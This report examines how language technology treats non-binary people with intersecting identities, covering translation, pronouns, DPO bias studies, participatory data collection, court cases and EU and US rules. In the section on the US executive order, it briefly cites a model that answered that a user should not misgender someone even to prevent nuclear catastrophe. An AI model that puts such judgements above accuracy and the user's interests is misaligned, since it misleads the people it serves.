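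These studies all cover translation out of English. They could help a non-binary immigrant in Italy who receives a translated letter, but not one whose Bengali statement is translated into English with "he". Whether a translation should use gender-neutral wording or make a person's non-binary gender visible also depends on their situation. If someone is seeking asylum because of their gender, neutral wording could remove the most important fact in the case.

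### Asking people for their pronouns

The simplest way to stop software from guessing someone's pronouns is to have it ask. The best models in the test by Tang and colleagues nearly always used the stated pronouns. However, Shan and colleagues found that models' results varied more from one run to the next with neopronouns than with "he" and "she". Someone who uses neopronouns could therefore enter them once and still get different treatment on different days.

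A single pronoun setting would also fail many people with combined identities. People who use different pronouns in different languages would need a setting for each. A saved "they/them" could out someone to relatives who share their phone, or to a government that reads the record. Making the setting optional and letting people change it for each conversation would be safer. The setting would still cover only the user, so someone writing a letter about a non-binary friend would have to specify the friend's pronouns separately.

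### Training on human preferences

Companies often train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. In a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer adjusts the model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Before DPO, developers usually train the model on examples of good answers alone, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

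Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, tested how this affects bias against transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people. They took four models at four stages of training and had them continue sentences such as "Alex is genderfluid and". Another program then labelled each text as positive, neutral or negative towards the person. The table shows how many percentage points more often the texts were negative about gender-diverse people than about people with binary genders:

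| Model | Original | Fine-tuning only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

With both steps, the gap grew in three of the four models, even though the preference data was meant to make them helpful and harmless. DPO alone clearly reduced the gap in the two Pythia models and increased it in Llama 13B. In one case, the original Llama 13B continued a sentence about an "out and proud bigender person" with a calm remark about transitioning. In the continuation after DPO, the person "is living a lie" and fears being fired.

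A negative text can be sympathetic rather than prejudiced, as in a story about discrimination. A second test measured stigma more directly, using pairs of offensive statements, one about a gender-diverse group and one about a binary gender. It calculated which statement in each pair DPO had made relatively more likely. In seven of eight models, DPO favored the statement about gender-diverse people in more than half of the pairs. The highest share was 91.5%, for Llama 13B after both steps.

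The researchers suggest that the safety data may be part of the cause. Some of it contains insults and sexual material, included to teach models to refuse. DPO shows a model both the better and the worse answer, whereas fine-tuning shows only the better one, which may still contain harmful content. The researchers did not test this explanation. The models are also old and fairly small, and the study did not vary race, disability or language.

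Annotators' own prejudices are another possible cause. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) modifies DPO to estimate how much each annotator favours answers with a particular attribute, such as a name that suggests an ethnicity, and to correct for it. In data with artificial biases, ordinary DPO raised the probability of the favoured attribute from a balanced start to 96%, and the modified method removed 81% to 95% of that increase. The reported test with real annotators concerned a preference for long answers, and the method removed about half of that effect.

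A developer could declare a combination, such as "describes a Black non-binary person", as the attribute to correct for, but someone has to think of it first. The votes also show only how annotators' biases differ, so the votes alone could not reveal a prejudice against Black non-binary people that every annotator shared.

### How a fix for one group can hurt another

A developer might improve coreference resolution by adding thousands of training sentences in which people called Emily and Riley use "they". The overall error rate for non-binary people would fall, but the system might still fail on "Harpreet". The gap between non-binary people with Western and non-Western names would then grow, without anyone's results getting worse.

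Attempts to reduce bias can also do direct damage. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to reduce bias between men and women in three small language models, then tested them on questions about other characteristics from the BBQ bias benchmark. Overall accuracy, however, rose for every characteristic, including on questions about transgender people, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

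Among questions that gave too little information to answer, all three models got significantly worse at those about physical appearance. Llama 3.1 also got worse at those about disability and sexual orientation. These losses did not show in the average because of large gains on the questions with clear answers.

A company that reduces gender bias in its chatbot could therefore make the chatbot more likely to make negative assumptions about someone because of their body size or disability. A fat or disabled non-binary person might benefit from the first change but be harmed by the second. Paraschou and colleagues tested each characteristic separately, so the net effect on such a person is unknown. Their training and test questions also came from the same benchmark, so the results might differ in ordinary conversations.

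The practical lesson is to measure combinations of identities both before and after any fix.

### Building data with the people affected

Developers could avoid some of these mistakes if people with intersecting identities helped decide what to collect and test. In *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (September 2026), Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues propose how queer people could do this for speech recordings, but they have not yet built a data set this way.

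Sheppard and colleagues would start a project with the community and ask who might be left out, considering race, disability, language and dialect. In ordinary projects, researchers decide what they need and then recruit speakers. As a warning from their own field, they cite Queer in AI, a network of researchers that would be an obvious place to find volunteers but whose members mostly come from richer countries and speak English. A project that recruited only there would miss many of the people who depend most on speech software or translation.

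Participants would then decide together what kind of speech to record and who may use it. Recorded conversations about queer life would be useful for testing toxicity filters, but they could include intimate details that someone later wants to delete. Each person would choose whether to record speech, label it or help run the project, and could withdraw their data.

The precedent is StammerTalk, in which people who stutter built a collection of Chinese stuttered speech. The members wanted the recordings to be public, although researchers who work with sensitive speech usually recommend strict security. In a later survey, participants said they felt empowered. Even in this project, the core team had designed the work before the speakers joined.

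Releasing recordings publicly is riskier for many queer speakers. Labeling a recording "non-binary" outs the speaker, while a label such as "woman" reveals little that is sensitive. A speaker who is also seeking asylum may have more to lose. Withdrawing a recording later offers limited protection, because deleting it doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it or the copies other people have made.

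Participation also takes work. Sheppard and colleagues suggest payment or authorship as possible rewards. Authorship may help a researcher's career, but it could out a speaker whose family doesn't know they are non-binary. Payment is more useful to someone who would lose wages by taking part, though it can cause trouble for immigrants who aren't allowed to work. If a project seeks the view of a disabled Black non-binary refugee on everything, the same few people will get every request. A project can reduce this burden by paying them well and asking them only questions that nobody else can answer.

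### Review, correction and refusal

People can also catch errors after software has made them. Ellerton (2026) reported in *GLAAD Warns AI Could Amplify LGBTQ Bias* that GLAAD, an American LGBTQ organisation, called on developers that year to maintain continuous human oversight and up-to-date training data. The choice of reviewer matters a great deal for someone with combined identities. A bilingual reviewer can spot a wrong "he" in a translation, but may not know why the error matters unless they have also learned about non-binary people.

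A person who discovers an error needs a way to correct it. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in *Deldits* in March 2025. An Iranian trans man had refugee status in Hungary, which he had sought on the basis of his gender identity, but the asylum register recorded him as female. The authorities refused to change the entry without proof of surgery. The court held that EU data protection law gave him a right to have inaccurate data corrected, and that the state could not require surgery for the correction.

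Asking for a correction to a register is a rare example of a remedy tested by someone who was both transgender and a refugee. It is less clearly useful to non-binary people, because a register with only "male" and "female" has no accurate option for them. The refugee also knew what the register contained, whereas people can't ask for a correction to a machine-written summary they have never seen.

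Another way to prevent wrong labels is to not ask people for their gender. In January 2025, the same court ruled on a case that the French association Mousse had brought about SNCF Connect, a ticket seller that made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". The court found that a company doesn't need this information to sell a train ticket and could use a neutral greeting instead. Leaving out the question protects anyone who would rather not state a gender, without requiring them to explain why.

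Opting out of a whole system is harder. Weber and colleagues want language technology to let people do so, but a right to refuse helps little without an alternative. A native speaker can easily stop using a translation app, but an immigrant who refuses machine translation needs a human interpreter, and someone who can't speak without a device can't simply stop using it. According to Ellerton, GLAAD also warns that a few American companies supply the models behind almost all other apps, so a person who leaves one app may end up using the same model in the next.

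### What EU and US rules name

EU courts once failed to recognise combined discrimination, as did the judge in the General Motors case. David Parris, a gay lecturer in Dublin, wanted his partner to receive a survivor's pension. The pension scheme required couples to have married or entered a civil partnership before the employee turned 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, when Parris was already over 60, so gay employees of his age could not meet the condition. In 2016 the Court of Justice rejected his separate claims of sexual orientation and age discrimination, then ruled that there was "no new category of discrimination resulting from the combination".

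The EU's 2023 Pay Transparency Directive recognizes intersectional discrimination in pay, which it defines as "discrimination based on a combination of sex and any other ground" that EU equality law protects, such as ethnic origin, disability, religion or age. Lawmakers reasoned that some women, including disabled women and Roma women, face disadvantages that comparing men with women can miss. Member states had until June 2026 to put the directive into national law.

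The directive offers limited protection to non-binary people harmed by language technology. It covers only pay, applies to combined grounds of discrimination only when one of them is sex, and leaves each country to decide whether to recognize a third gender. It also doesn't require employers to collect data on characteristics other than sex, so a worker may have the right to complain about discrimination on combined grounds but lack the figures to prove it.

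The EU's AI Act covers relevant software such as systems that screen job applicants or help officials assess asylum claims. It requires developers of these "high-risk" systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to make human oversight possible. The Act doesn't define intersectional discrimination, so it's unclear how far developers must check for bias against people with particular combinations of identities. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and asylum.

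The US government has moved in the opposite direction. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a threat to reliable AI, and lists "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism" as part of DEI in AI. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

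The order justifies this with examples of models that put ideology before accuracy. One model generated images that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Another generated an answer saying that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Few people would defend either output, and a government has good reason to want accurate software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the order would discourage companies from reducing bias and so make models less accurate.

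The order's effect depends largely on how agencies apply it. It covers federal purchases, not private products, and it allows judgements that a user's own prompt asks for, so a model that calls someone "they" on request seems compatible with it. So does a name recogniser that makes fewer mistakes with Black non-binary people's names, because it is more accurate. But a company that wants federal contracts may decide it's safer not to test for such mistakes, particularly if the report would have to use the word "intersectional".

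In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the order's principles into their contracts for language models, to update their procurement policies by March 2026, and to require a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. If a federal system changed a non-binary immigrant's "they" to "he", that person could perhaps report the output as inaccurate, though the order was plainly written to address other complaints.
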